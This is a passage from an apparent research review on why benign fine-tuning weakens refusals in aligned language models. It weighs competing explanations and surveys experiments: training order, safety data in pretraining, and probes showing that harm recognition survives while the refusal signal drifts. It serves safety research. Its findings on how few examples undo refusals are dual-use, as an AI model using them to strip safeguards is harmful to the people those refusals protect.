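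Whether this explanation can account for all of the damage depends on how many good solutions the user's task has. In the one-weight example, the task's optimum was at $a = 1$, where refusals were badly damaged, and smaller steps would have reached the same point more slowly. A large model has many settings of its weights that do the new task about equally well, and which one training reaches depends on the path it takes. If gentle training reaches one that keeps refusals intact, the damage was avoidable.

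All of this is compatible with forgetting as a mechanism. Kim and colleagues describe the safety loss as catastrophic forgetting, but argue that it is much less severe than others have reported. They disagree with supporters of the forgetting explanation mainly about how much forgetting remains after careful training.

### Curvature

The curvature account is the argument by Springer and colleagues that training can turn towards the directions that matter for refusal even when its first updates avoid them. Let $g_{\text{user}}$ be the gradient of the user's loss at the aligned weights and $H_{\text{user}}$ its matrix of second derivatives. After a short training time $t$, roughly the learning rate times the number of steps, the weights have moved by

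$$\Delta(t) \approx -t\, g_{\text{user}} + \frac{t^2}{2}\, H_{\text{user}}\, g_{\text{user}}$$

The first term is the direction in which training sets out, and the second is the bend.

An invented example with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows how this works. Suppose refusals depend only on $a$, with a safety loss of $50a^2$, and the loss on the user's task is $-b - ab$. Both weights start at 0, where changing $a$ does not affect the user's loss, so training at first moves only $b$. Once $b$ is above zero, raising $a$ also lowers the user's loss, so training begins to raise $a$ too. After a short training time $t$, $b \approx t$ and $a \approx t^2/2$, which gives a safety loss of about $12.5\,t^4$.

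Springer and colleagues prove the general result under three conditions. The skill's sensitivity must lie in a few sharply curved directions, the first gradient must have almost no component along them, and the training path must bend into them with at least some minimum strength. The resulting damage, which they call structurally inevitable, is inevitable only for tasks that meet all three conditions, and the proof does not show that a given dataset meets the third. The proof also covers only an initial stretch of training and assumes smooth losses and infinitely small steps, whereas real training takes finite steps on random batches.

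Their experiments support the first condition but do not measure the bend, which takes too much computation in a language model. Instead, they calculated an overlap score, which estimates how far the finished weight change lies along the sharp directions, for seven datasets and two models, with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters. The score mostly separated the damaging datasets from the ordinary ones under full fine-tuning, but it did not track harmfulness clearly under LoRA. Even where it worked, the score can't show that training bent towards the sharp directions, because it would be just as high if training had headed there from the start. Some runs also did no measurable damage. After LoRA training on dialogue summaries or school maths, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 1.10 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, against 1.11 before.

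Another implication is that a map of the sensitive directions, drawn once before fine-tuning, may go out of date as the weights move. The penalty that Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed relies on such a map. In *Unforgotten Safety*, it reduced harmful compliance after maths training only from 66.0% to 44.8%. An outdated map could explain this limited reduction, but so could a poor initial estimate of the curvature.

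### Which accounts can be true together

The curvature account is better seen as a theory of how forgetting happens than as a rival to it. Springer and colleagues present their work partly as explaining why some skills are prone to catastrophic forgetting while general ability survives. In its weaker senses, forgetting can mean that loss on refusal data rises, or that weights are overwritten for lack of practice. Routing failure and poor optimisation can be forms of forgetting in both of these senses. Opposing training fits only the first, because it places the cause in what the new data teach rather than in a lack of practice.

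The poor-optimisation and curvature explanations predict different effects from smaller steps. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth and taking ten times as many steps leaves $t$ unchanged, so the curvature explanation predicts about the same damage, while poor optimisation predicts less. Both could still contribute to the damage in a single run, with large steps causing some early and curvature adding more later.

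In the table, "forgetting" means the mechanism, and a dash means an account has no clear prediction for that test. Several entries are inferences from the accounts, not predictions their supporters have published.

| Test | Forgetting | Output routing | Opposing training | Poor optimisation | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training order | Late, brief learning fades more | Shallow refusals fade more, whenever learned | What the later data teach matters most | – | Sharply curved skills fade more, whenever learned |
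| Other late skills | Fade if the data don't exercise them | Survive unless they need the same late step | Survive unless the data oppose them | Fade too | Fade if equally sharp |
| Recognition of harm | Can survive; disappears only under erasure | Survives | Can survive | – | – |
| Replay of refusals | Protects | Protects by exercising the connection | Protects, but strongly opposing data need more | Helps, but careful training needs little | Protects by pulling the weights back |
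| Relearning | Large savings unless erased | Large savings | – | – | Fast, but equally fast the first time |
| Amount of training | Damage grows with drift | A small change can be enough | Damage grows with the number of opposing examples | Step size and noise matter more than length | Slow start, then a steep rise, even with tiny steps |
| Kind of harmless data | Matters through the size and direction of drift | Matters if it changes how answers begin | Matters most | Matters less than training settings | Matters through the strength of the bend |
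| Model size | Larger models lose less only if they forget less | – | – | – | – |
| Compatible with | Routing, poor optimisation, curvature | Every other account, but not erasure of recognition | Routing; forgetting only as a description | Forgetting, routing | Forgetting, routing |

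## Are refusals lost because they were learned late and briefly?

Developers teach refusal near the end of training, with far less data than pretraining uses, so refusals should be fragile if the forgetting explanation is right. But lateness and brevity are separate possible causes. Giving the model the same safety data earlier should make refusals last longer if the problem is lateness, while adding more safety data at any stage should do so if the problem is brevity.

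### Reversing the order of training

Ung and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on a safety task and then an ordinary one, and then in the opposite order. They used the pretrained model because a chat model's existing refusals could have obscured the results. They trained on each task for 100 steps and averaged each result over three runs.

The ordinary tasks were ARC, which contains school science questions, and CommonsenseQA and CommonsenseQA 2.0, which contain common-sense questions. The safety tasks were BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions about people; ToxiGen, in which the model labels statements about minority groups as toxic or not; and SaFeRDialogues, which teaches a model to respond gracefully when someone objects to an offensive remark.

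Each cell below shows how many percentage points the safety task lost when it came first, then how many the ordinary task lost when it came first. A negative number is an improvement.

| Safety task | Paired with ARC | Paired with CommonsenseQA | Paired with CommonsenseQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 43.45 / 1.02 | 46.85 / 16.87 | 13.52 / 7.37 |
| ToxiGen | 6.87 / 0.10 | 3.98 / −0.05 | 38.05 / 9.29 |
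| SaFeRDialogues | 3.21 / 0.38 | 0.84 / −0.03 | 4.36 / −1.00 |

The safety task lost more in all nine pairs, as the forgetting explanation predicts. The gap ranged from less than one point to more than 42.

Some of the gap reflects how far each task's score could fall before reaching chance. CommonsenseQA 2.0 and ToxiGen both have two possible answers, so guessing gives about 50%, but the trained model scored only 61% on CommonsenseQA 2.0 and 91% on ToxiGen. When Ung and colleagues paired these two, training on either task removed most of the other's lead over guessing (84% for CommonsenseQA 2.0 and 92% for ToxiGen). By this measure, BBQ held up better than CommonsenseQA 2.0, losing 21% of its lead against 67%. In the remaining pairs that involve BBQ or ToxiGen, the safety task still lost more. For example, BBQ lost 67% of its lead after training on ARC, while ARC lost only 2% after training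 on BBQ.

Neither the timing nor the length of training can directly explain why the safety tasks lost more in these results, because both tasks came after pretraining, both got 100 steps, and Ung and colleagues compared each one in the same position. Learning a task late could still matter indirectly. A pretrained model already knows a good deal of school science, so 100 steps on ARC may mostly teach it how to format its answers, whereas performance on BBQ may depend more on what the model learned in its 100 steps.

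Ung and colleagues favour an explanation based on curvature. After training on each task alone, they measured how sharply that task's loss curves in its sharpest direction. BBQ and ToxiGen ended in much sharper minima than the ordinary tasks. SaFeRDialogues did not, and the model also forgot little of it. Across the six tasks, curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in average forgetting ($R^2 = 0.85$), in line with the second-order estimate. But six tasks are a small sample, and they also differ in format and difficulty. Attempts to change the curvature gave less clear results. A higher learning rate on the first task, which should lead to a wider minimum, reduced forgetting for BBQ and SaFeRDialogues but increased it for ToxiGen.

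Forgetting was also uneven within a single task. The ToxiGen training data had equal numbers of examples about each minority group, and the model learned them all together. But after training on CommonsenseQA 2.0, accuracy for the worst-affected group fell 10 points more than the average.

The three safety tasks involve labelling statements, choosing unbiased answers and responding to criticism, mostly in a multiple-choice format. None involves refusing a harmful request, so the experiment is better evidence that models easily forget some safety-related training than that they forget refusals in particular.

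### Adding more refusal training

*When Safety Routing Breaks* varied the amount of refusal training directly. The researchers started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already refuse most harmful requests, and trained one version of each on 256 extra safety examples and another on 10,000. Each example pairs a harmful prompt with a refusal written by GPT-4o. Training made five passes through the data in batches of 20, which is about 64 steps for the smaller set and 2,500 for the larger.

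They then trained every version for about 25 steps on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca or Dolly and tested it on HEx-PHI, the harmful requests from Qi and colleagues' 2023 study. The table gives harmful compliance.

| Model | Extra refusal examples | Before | Alpaca, full fine-tuning | Dolly, full fine-tuning | Alpaca, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 6.2% | 75.4% | 66.9% | 2.4% |
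| Llama-3.1-8B | 256 | 0% | 85.7% | 71.0% | 24.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 64.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 7.3% | 63.6% | 73.6% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 256 | 0% | 72.4% | 79.6% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 2.5% |

Under full fine-tuning, the versions with 10,000 examples always complied with fewer harmful requests than those with 256, so the brevity of refusal training probably plays some part. Compliance was 5 to 26 points lower, which is a modest benefit for about forty times as much data, and the smaller differences may be noise. In another comparison in the paper, again with 100 random Alpaca examples, the two Llama versions reached 83.0% and 63.4% compliance. Even after 2,500 steps of refusal training, 25 steps on harmless data made the models comply with about 60% to 68% of harmful requests.

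The original models fit the brevity claim less well, because durability did not simply increase with the amount of refusal training. They had the least refusal training, yet after full fine-tuning they complied less than the versions with 256 extra examples in all four comparisons. On Alpaca, the original Qwen model also did slightly better than the version with 10,000. Brief training on stock refusals may have replaced some of the more varied behaviour that Meta and Alibaba had built up in post-training, but the paper does not test this.

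On StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, fine-tuning seemed to undo the most recent training first. The 10,000 extra examples raised the refusal rate from 44.8% to 90.5%, and training on 100 harmless examples brought it back down to 47.0%, close to where it began. On HEx-PHI, however, both model families ended up complying far more often than before the extra safety training, so they must also have lost refusals that came from the original developers.

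The method of safety training made little difference. A Llama model that learned to refuse through DPO went from complying with 0% of harmful requests to 67.0% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. Safety training can therefore be easy to undo even when it doesn't consist of copying stock refusals.

### Comparing refusals with other skills

If models lose refusals because they learned them late and briefly, they should lose other things they learned that way to a similar degree. *When Safety Routing Breaks* tests this with SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and MUSE-News, a test of knowledge from news articles. The researchers trained the original models on each skill and then fine-tuned them on the same 100 Alpaca examples.

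| Skill and model | Original model | After skill training | After 100 Alpaca examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, Llama-3.1-8B | 92.6 | 90.9 | 77.4 |
| SciQ, Qwen2.5-7B | 94.1 | 96.1 | 91.4 |
| MUSE-News, Llama-3.1-8B | 44.6 | 46.2 | 39.8 |
| MUSE-News, Qwen2.5-7B | 32.1 | 39.4 | 37.9 |

The paper concludes that refusal is unusually fragile, since these scores fell much less than harmful compliance rose. But SciQ is a poor example of a skill learned late, because the original Llama model already scored 92.6 and the extra training slightly lowered its score. Only Qwen on MUSE-News made a substantial late gain, improving by 7.3 points and then losing 1.5 of them. That is some evidence against the idea that a model loses whatever it learned last, but it is a single result.

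Accuracy and compliance also have different scales. Guessing on a four-option test scores 25%, so Llama lost about a fifth of its lead over guessing when its SciQ score fell from 90.9% to 77.4%. Compliance has no such baseline, and its practical maximum can be well below 100%, because even the pretrained Llama-2-7B, with no safety training, gave harmful answers only 68.6% of the time. By that rough standard, compliance of 60% to 86% suggests that most refusals were lost.

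The same disturbance can also change the two measures by very different amounts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's margin for refusing over complying is about 2 on almost every harmful request, while its margin for the right answer on science questions is spread evenly from 0 to 10. Lowering every margin by 3 would flip nearly all the refusals but only 30% of the science answers. The difference would come from how the margins are distributed, since they all fell by the same amount.

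General knowledge suffered in these experiments too. The original Llama model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 68.6 to 55.0 after training on the 100 Alpaca examples, a loss of almost a third of its lead over guessing. A simple rule that what is learned last is lost first would not explain this drop, because most of what MMLU tests comes from pretraining. A more likely cause is the training recipe, which updated every weight at a learning rate two and a half times the one Meta recommended for Llama-2. With LoRA, the same model kept both its knowledge and its refusals, scoring 68.2 on MMLU and complying with only 2.4% of harmful requests.

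Other results in the paper do point to a special weakness in refusals. Full fine-tuning lowered the original Qwen model's MMLU score by only 4.6 points but raised its compliance from 7.3% to 63.6%. LoRA training slightly improved the MMLU score of the Llama version with 256 extra safety examples, while compliance rose from zero to 24.5%. Refusals can therefore weaken without a general loss of ability. For Llama under full fine-tuning, though, it is hard to tell how much of the rise in compliance is specific to refusals and how much comes from broad damage to the model.

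### Why a small dataset might give way to a large one

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason why brief training should be fragile. It treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A model that predicts text well can encode it in fewer bits, so its training loss also measures how well it compresses its data. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, so it gets the best overall compression by favouring the dataset that makes up most of the text, which is the pretraining data.

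They then ask what happens when a little new data joins a large pretraining dataset and a small alignment dataset. The model's fit to both gets worse, but by very different amounts. If $|\mathcal{D}_i|$ is the size of dataset $i$ and $\Delta_i$ is how much worse the model fits it, their result is roughly

$$|\mathcal{D}_i| \times \Delta_i \approx \text{constant}$$

They compare the pretraining data and the safety data to two springs joined end to end. The same force pulls on both, and the weaker spring, which represents the smaller dataset, stretches further. With 10 trillion tokens of pretraining text and 10 million tokens of safety data, the model's fit to the safety data would get worse a million times as fast as its fit to the pretraining text.

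This argument concerns the size of the datasets, not their order. The theorem describes a model that compresses all three datasets together, so its prediction would be the same if the safety data had come first. The theorem also applies only when the new dataset is much smaller than the alignment dataset, which isn't always true of a customer's data. It assumes that the text follows a particular statistical distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as the theory's main limitation.

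Their experiments are only partly about benign fine-tuning. In one, they saved three checkpoints during instruction tuning, then trained earlier checkpoints to imitate the answers of later ones, and later checkpoints to imitate earlier ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier answers gave a lower training loss for every model and dataset they tried, which they take as a sign that models resist moving away from pretraining. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and a lower loss might also mean that the earlier checkpoint's answers were easier to predict.

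In another experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer, but they deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. This goes against the idea that longer safety training lasts better, and it conflicts with *When Safety Routing Breaks*, where 10,000 refusal examples had an advantage over 256. The results may differ because Ji and colleagues used openly unsafe answers, which directly teach the opposite of the safety training. Using checkpoints of a small model, TinyLlama, they also found that safety fell faster at first when the model had seen more pretraining text. This fits the idea that the relative size of the two datasets matters, but the evidence again covers only unsafe data.

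### Putting safety data into pretraining

Developers can test more directly whether learning refusals late matters by teaching safety earlier. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of text. All the models then went through the same instruction tuning, which included refusals, after which they nearly always refused harmful requests. Differences emerged when the researchers fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

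The model pretrained on ordinary web text then complied with 38.8% of harmful requests. Keeping only the safest text raised compliance to 43.8%, perhaps because the model had never learned what harmful content looks like. Adding harmful text rewritten to explain the dangers lowered compliance to 33.6%. Dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests reduced it to 25.1%, and educational texts about why the behaviour is wrong reduced it to 20.0%. The late refusal training was the same each time, so how well it lasted depended on what the model had learned before.

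Maini and colleagues also tried marking harmful passages with a special tag, so that the model could later avoid continuations likely to produce the tag. After fine-tuning on maths, the model's compliance was about 8% if it had seen the tags in pretraining, but about 30% if it had seen them only in instruction tuning. But in all these comparisons, the models that learned about safety earlier also saw much more safety data. The rewritten text alone came to more than 100 billion tokens, so the results could reflect the amount of safety training as much as its timing.

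In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), from the same research group, varied the starting point, adding the safety data from the beginning, after 20% of pretraining, after 60%, or never. After fine-tuning on maths, the model that started at about 20% was the safest under ordinary text generation. Neither an earlier start nor more safety data can explain this result alone, because the model that started at the beginning had the most safety data and was less safe. Sam and colleagues acknowledge that starting earlier also meant more safety data, and suggest that safety training may take hold better once a model has learned the basics of language. When they used the harm tags to steer generation, however, starting from the beginning worked best. The models that started at 0% or 20% were also slightly more willing to answer harmless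 requests, so early safety data did not simply make them refuse everything.

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of timing separately from amount in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. They pretrained small models on web text, taught them about music, and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. Every model saw the music data exactly once, but some saw part of it during pretraining. Moving more of it into pretraining made the models worse at predicting music text before the chemistry fine-tuning, but better afterwards. This is good evidence that timing matters independently of amount, which the size argument of Ji and colleagues gives no reason to expect.

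In another set of runs, Feng and colleagues continued the music training until the models stopped improving. Models with and without early exposure then performed almost equally well, but those with early exposure forgot less after fine-tuning. A skill can be less durable when a model learns it late, even if the training was not cut short. Feng and colleagues suggest that early exposure lets the model develop specialised features for the skill, which later training is less likely to disturb. Their main models had only 135 million parameters, though some runs used one billion, and they measured prediction loss on music and instruction data. Nobody has run the same fixed-exposure test on refusals.

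### When late safety training lasts

Several experiments suggest that safety training can last even if it doesn't come especially early. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), two copies of a Pythia language model were trained on a final 500 million tokens, one on safety text and the other on ordinary web text, before identical post-training. A round of DPO then lowered the refusal rate by 18.2 percentage points in the web-text model and 10.5 in the safety-text model. But the safety-text model started from a lower refusal rate, 59.0% against 79.6%. Relative to these starting rates, the difference between the drops is much smaller, at about 23% for the web-text model and 18% for the safety-text model.

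*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) also found that safety data can work when added late. Models with 6.9 billion parameters were trained on synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well in high-stakes situations. Models that saw these documents throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action in 13.2% of test scenarios after post-training. Models that saw them only in the last 1% of training, with about a tenth as many documents, did so in 15.2%. Benign fine-tuning did not return the models to their earlier tendencies, contrary to what the argument of Ji and colleagues implies. In the test, however, models choose between two described actions, so they might keep making good choices there while refusing fewer harmful requests.

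In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) placed safety training between pretraining and post-training, using about 200 million tokens, a tiny amount compared with pretraining. They had the model write out the goal, the relevant facts and the likely consequences before answering both harmful requests and ordinary problems, then trained it on the outputs that passed a quality check. This lowered average harmful compliance in three Qwen3 models from 25–34% to 5–8%. The models kept most of that improvement through later fine-tuning on general data with no safety examples. They also complied with harmful requests less often than models trained with the methods from *Safety Pretraining* or *Alignment Pretraining*.

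This safety training was late and fairly brief, yet it lasted, possibly because it used the same form of reasoning as the ordinary tasks. If training on general data keeps exercising that reasoning, it may also help preserve the safety behaviour that depends on it. This would fit the forgetting mechanism, but retention would then depend more on how much a skill shares with later training than on when the model learned it.

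*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports even better protection from teaching a model during pretraining to reflect regularly on safety. Harmful compliance stayed near zero after benign fine-tuning. But the fine-tuning data for every model included about 30 examples from its own earlier instruction tuning, which may also have protected the refusals. The comparison between models is still fair, but the near-zero figure does not show how well early safety training lasts without such examples.

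A small amount of contradictory data can undo even extensive earlier training. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose crews for trading ships in an invented world. They mid-trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with more than 100 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens describing a charter of fair rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter cut this to 13%.

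The task does not involve refusals, and even the ambiguous examples gave the model practice making choices that agreed with the charter. But the comparison keeps the timing and amount of the earlier training the same and changes only 2% of the later data. The resulting 77-point fall is larger than any difference that timing or amount produced in the refusal experiments, which suggests that a few examples that oppose a learned behaviour can matter more than how early or how thoroughly the model learned it.

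## Does the model still recognise harmful requests?

A refusal rate can't distinguish a model that no longer recognises harmful requests from one that recognises them and answers anyway. Testing the erasure claim therefore requires examining the model's internal representations.

### Reading harmfulness from internal states

For every token a language model reads, each layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies these numbers by fixed weights and adds up the results to give a score. Cao and colleagues fitted probes on eight aligned models to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied them unchanged to fine-tuned versions of the same models. An unchanged probe succeeds only if the information is still in the form the aligned model used, whereas a probe refitted on the fine-tuned model could also find it in a new form.

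Cao and colleagues fitted the probes on 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests and tested them on another 288 of each. They took the harmful requests from two public sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, and the harmless ones from Dolly and Alpaca. They kept the harmless requests out of the fine-tuning data.

Each of the eight models (8 to 32 billion parameters) went through 15 LoRA runs of 1,600 examples, with three random seeds for each of five harmless datasets (Alpaca, Dolly, programming instructions, school maths and medical exam questions). Full fine-tuning of two models on Alpaca, Dolly and the programming instructions added 18 runs, for a total of 138.

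Before a chat model receives a user's request, the software adds a few template tokens after it to mark where the assistant's reply should begin. Cao and colleagues read the hidden states at the last token of the request, where the model has processed the whole request, and at the last token of the template, where it computes the first token of its answer.

Earlier work gave a reason to expect different results at these two points. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* identifies one direction in a model's hidden states for harmfulness and another for refusal. Harmfulness is easiest to read at the end of the request, and refusal at the end of the template. Shifting the states along the harmfulness direction can make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful. Shifting them along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing whether the model treats the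 request as harmful.

To compare models, Cao and colleagues first measure how far apart a probe's scores for the two kinds of request are:

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma}$$

Here each $\mu$ is the average score for one kind of request, and $\sigma$ is the typical spread of scores within a kind. Retention is the share of this separation that remains after fine-tuning:

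$$\text{retention} = \frac{d'_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{d'_{\text{aligned}}}$$

A retention of 1 means the frozen probe separates the requests as well as before, and 0 means the average scores no longer differ. Each model's retention is the median over the layers in the second half of the network, excluding the last few.

### What changed and what did not

At the request's last token, retention was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 fine-tuned models. A randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one at least 99.87% of the time. The most compliant model, a version of Ministral-8B trained on programming instructions, answered 91.7% of harmful requests, up from 24.3% before fine-tuning, and its retention at that token was 1.03. Across all the models, retention at that token was almost unrelated to the rise in harmful compliance.

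In the models whose refusals weakened, fine-tuning typically moved the hidden states at the request by about half the distance between the average harmful request and the average harmless one. But the probe still separated harmful requests from harmless ones as well as before.

The result was different at the template's last token. Median retention there was 0.38 in models with weakened refusal, which Cao and colleagues define as a rise in harmful compliance of at least 10 percentage points, and 0.87 in the rest. Harmful requests had drifted toward the harmless side, while harmless requests had stayed where they were. In the models with weakened refusal, the gap between the two groups' average scores shrank to about 0.53 of its original size, and the spread grew by a factor of about 1.3. Dividing 0.53 by 1.3 gives about 0.41, close to the median retention of 0.38.

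Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered the bank-robbery request after Alpaca training but still refused it after the same amount of training on school maths. At the template's last token, the request scored 1.02 before fine-tuning, 0.52 after Alpaca training and 1.01 after maths training, on a scale where 0 is the aligned model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones. At the request's last token, the probe still classified the request as harmful in both fine-tuned models.

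Other requests to the Alpaca-trained model show that a drop in the score tends to accompany compliance but does not guarantee it. The score for a request for tools that scrape email addresses fell from 0.65 to 0.01, and the model complied. The score for a request about stealing personal information stayed near 1, and the model refused. But when the score for a request about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria fell from 0.97 to 0.30, the model still declined, though with a warning instead of its stock refusal.

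The drift at the template's last token closely followed the loss of refusals. Within each of the eight models, every version with weakened refusals retained less at that token than every version that kept its refusals. The drift also helped distinguish the harmful requests a given model answered, which had a median score of 0.39, from those it still refused, which had a median of 0.62. The aligned model's scores poorly predicted which harmful requests it would answer after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning did not simply remove refusals for requests that had been borderline from the start.

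The drift also came early in the LoRA runs that ended with weakened refusals. After 25 of the 200 steps, median retention at the template's last token had already fallen to 0.50, while harmful compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. This timing is consistent with the change in the hidden state causing the change in behaviour, but the same weight updates could also cause both, with behaviour changing more slowly.

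### How far the probe results can be trusted

Cao and colleagues repeated the comparison with other probes and requests. The table gives median retention, and "weakened" and "kept" describe the model's refusals.

| What the probe reads | Request, weakened | Request, kept | Template, weakened | Template, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, frozen probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Harmfulness, probe refitted on each fine-tuned model | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
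| Harmfulness, frozen nonlinear probe | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Harmfulness, similar-looking safe and unsafe prompts (XSTest) | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Harmfulness, requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Length of the request, frozen probe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

In the main test, the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so a probe could partly rely on differences in style. The most important qualification comes from testing the probes on requests from collections they had never seen. They were less accurate on these, even in the aligned models. Retention at the request was 0.84 in the models with weakened refusals, so fine-tuning may have slightly weakened their recognition of harmful requests. The loss at the template's last token was still much larger. On XSTest, whose safe and unsafe prompts look alike, retention at the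 request was 0.96.

At the template's last token, the aligned models' probes flagged 97% to 99% of the new harmful requests, but also 47% to 83% of harmless prompts written to look harmful, which aligned models tend to refuse. At the request's last token, the probes flagged only 1% to 6% of those harmless prompts, but caught only 27% to 51% of the harmful requests. The template score therefore seems to track the model's inclination to refuse, while the request score seems to track something closer to the content. A developer who wanted to use the request probe as a harm detector would have to reset its cut-off for new kinds of request.

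Refitting the probe on each fine-tuned model raised median retention at the template's last token from 0.38 to 0.67, recovering a little under half of what the frozen probe had lost. That part of the information was still there in a different form, but a new linear probe couldn't recover the rest. Even with the original frozen probe, harmful requests almost always scored higher than harmless ones at this token, so the distinction had shrunk but not disappeared.

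Because request length is unrelated to harm, the probe for it tests whether fine-tuning disturbs the model's representations at the template's last token in general. Retention for length fell to 0.58 where refusals weakened and to 0.72 where they held. Some general overwriting is unsurprising, because every training example teaches the model how to begin an answer, and the model computes that beginning at this token. The forgetting mechanism predicts this kind of damage to unrelated information.

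General overwriting can't explain everything, though. The model kept information about harmfulness better than information about length where refusals held (0.87 against 0.72), but much worse where they weakened (0.38 against 0.58). Something moves harmful requests in particular toward the harmless side. The model may have lost a connection that only harmful requests use, or the training data may have taught it to answer whatever it receives. The probes can't distinguish between these explanations.

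A probe also cannot show that a model uses the information the probe detects, because a hidden state may encode harmfulness that no later layer uses. The steering experiments in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* give better evidence that the model uses this information, since steering along the harmfulness direction changed how the model judged a request. A natural next test would be to repeat these experiments on models that have stopped refusing harmful requests because of benign fine-tuning.

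Training on harmful examples seems to disturb internal states more than training on benign data. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that it turned harmfulness-related directions by an average of 54.4 degrees. This doesn't contradict the findings on benign data, partly because the harmful examples taught the model something different. A frozen probe might also still work after such a turn, since harmful and harmless requests can differ along many directions at once and the old direction may still separate them. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, also trained models on harmful examples. A frozen probe still largely ranked harmful requests above harmless ones afterwards, but classifying requests with its original cut-off was often little better than guessing.

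### Does the failure happen in the last layer?

*When Safety Routing Breaks* tries to locate the point where recognition fails to become a refusal. The researchers took the Llama model with 10,000 extra refusal examples and compared it with the same model after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. They first used a logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the hidden state of an earlier layer, to see which words that layer already favours. The score a model gives each possible next token is called a logit. For each layer $\ell$ they computed a margin:

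$$m_\ell = \max_{t \in \text{refusal}} z_\ell(t) - \max_{t \in \text{compliance}} z_\ell(t)$$

Here $z_\ell(t)$ is the logit of token $t$ at layer $\ell$. One set contains tokens typical of refusing, and the other contains tokens typical of complying. A positive margin means that the layer's logits favour refusing.

In the aligned model, the refusal score grew through the late layers and overtook the compliance score. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still grew, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher, so the refusal score never overtook it. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning overrides the refusal signal without erasing it. This fits the probe results, but a comparison with harmless requests would strengthen the conclusion. If the scores of refusal words also rise in the late layers for harmless requests, the rise is weak evidence that the model has recognised harm.

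Their second test, activation patching, intervenes in the computation. They ran both models on the same harmful request, copied the aligned model's hidden state at one layer into the fine-tuned model, and let the fine-tuned model finish. They made the copy at the position where the model computes the first token of its answer, and scored the effect as

$$\text{effect}(\ell) = \frac{m^{(\ell)} - m_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{m_{\text{aligned}} - m_{\text{fine-tuned}}}$$

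where $m^{(\ell)}$ is the final margin after a copy at layer $\ell$. An effect of 1 means that the copy restored the aligned model's whole preference for refusing. The effect grew with depth and reached 96.9% at the final layer. Copying the fine-tuned model's final-layer state into the aligned model did the reverse and made it favour compliance. The researchers take this as causal evidence that the final layer controls the switch between refusing and complying.

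The 96.9% figure is much weaker evidence than it looks. After the final layer, a model only rescales the hidden state and multiplies it by an output matrix to get the scores, so the margin depends only on the final-layer state and these two operations. If fine-tuning had left both operations unchanged, the copied state would reproduce the aligned model's scores, and the effect would be 100% for every request, whatever fine-tuning had done to the other layers. Even a model that no longer recognised harm at all would show this effect, because the copied state already contains the aligned model's answer.

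The final-layer result therefore mainly shows that fine-tuning barely changed the last rescaling and the output matrix. It can't show that the fault lies in the final layer, or that the fine-tuned model still recognises harm. The test also covers only one pair of models and measures a preference at the first token, not over the whole answer.

Copies at earlier layers are more informative, because the fine-tuned model's later layers still have to produce the answer. Lee and colleagues replaced a layer's full hidden state while the model read the request and at every step of its answer. They then looked for the earliest layer where this recovered at least half as much as a final-layer copy, which they treated as the ceiling. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that layer was around the middle of the network's 32. The altered layers above it could still produce a refusal from the copied state, so much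 of the important damage was in lower layers. These models had been fine-tuned on harmful examples, but Cao and colleagues found much the same depth with harmless data. In five of their eight models, the drift at the template's last token was visible by halfway through the network.

The curvature measurements in *When Safety Routing Breaks* point to the final layers, but they don't show that those layers caused the safety loss. In the last layer, curvature rose roughly elevenfold for refusals and only 1.2-fold for science questions. The curvature estimate also rises when a model fits the correct answers less well, and fine-tuning had damaged refusals much more than science answers, so the larger rise for refusals partly reflects that damage. This wouldn't explain why curvature kept falling in the middle layers, so the measurements do contain some information about location.

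### Other abilities that survive forgetting

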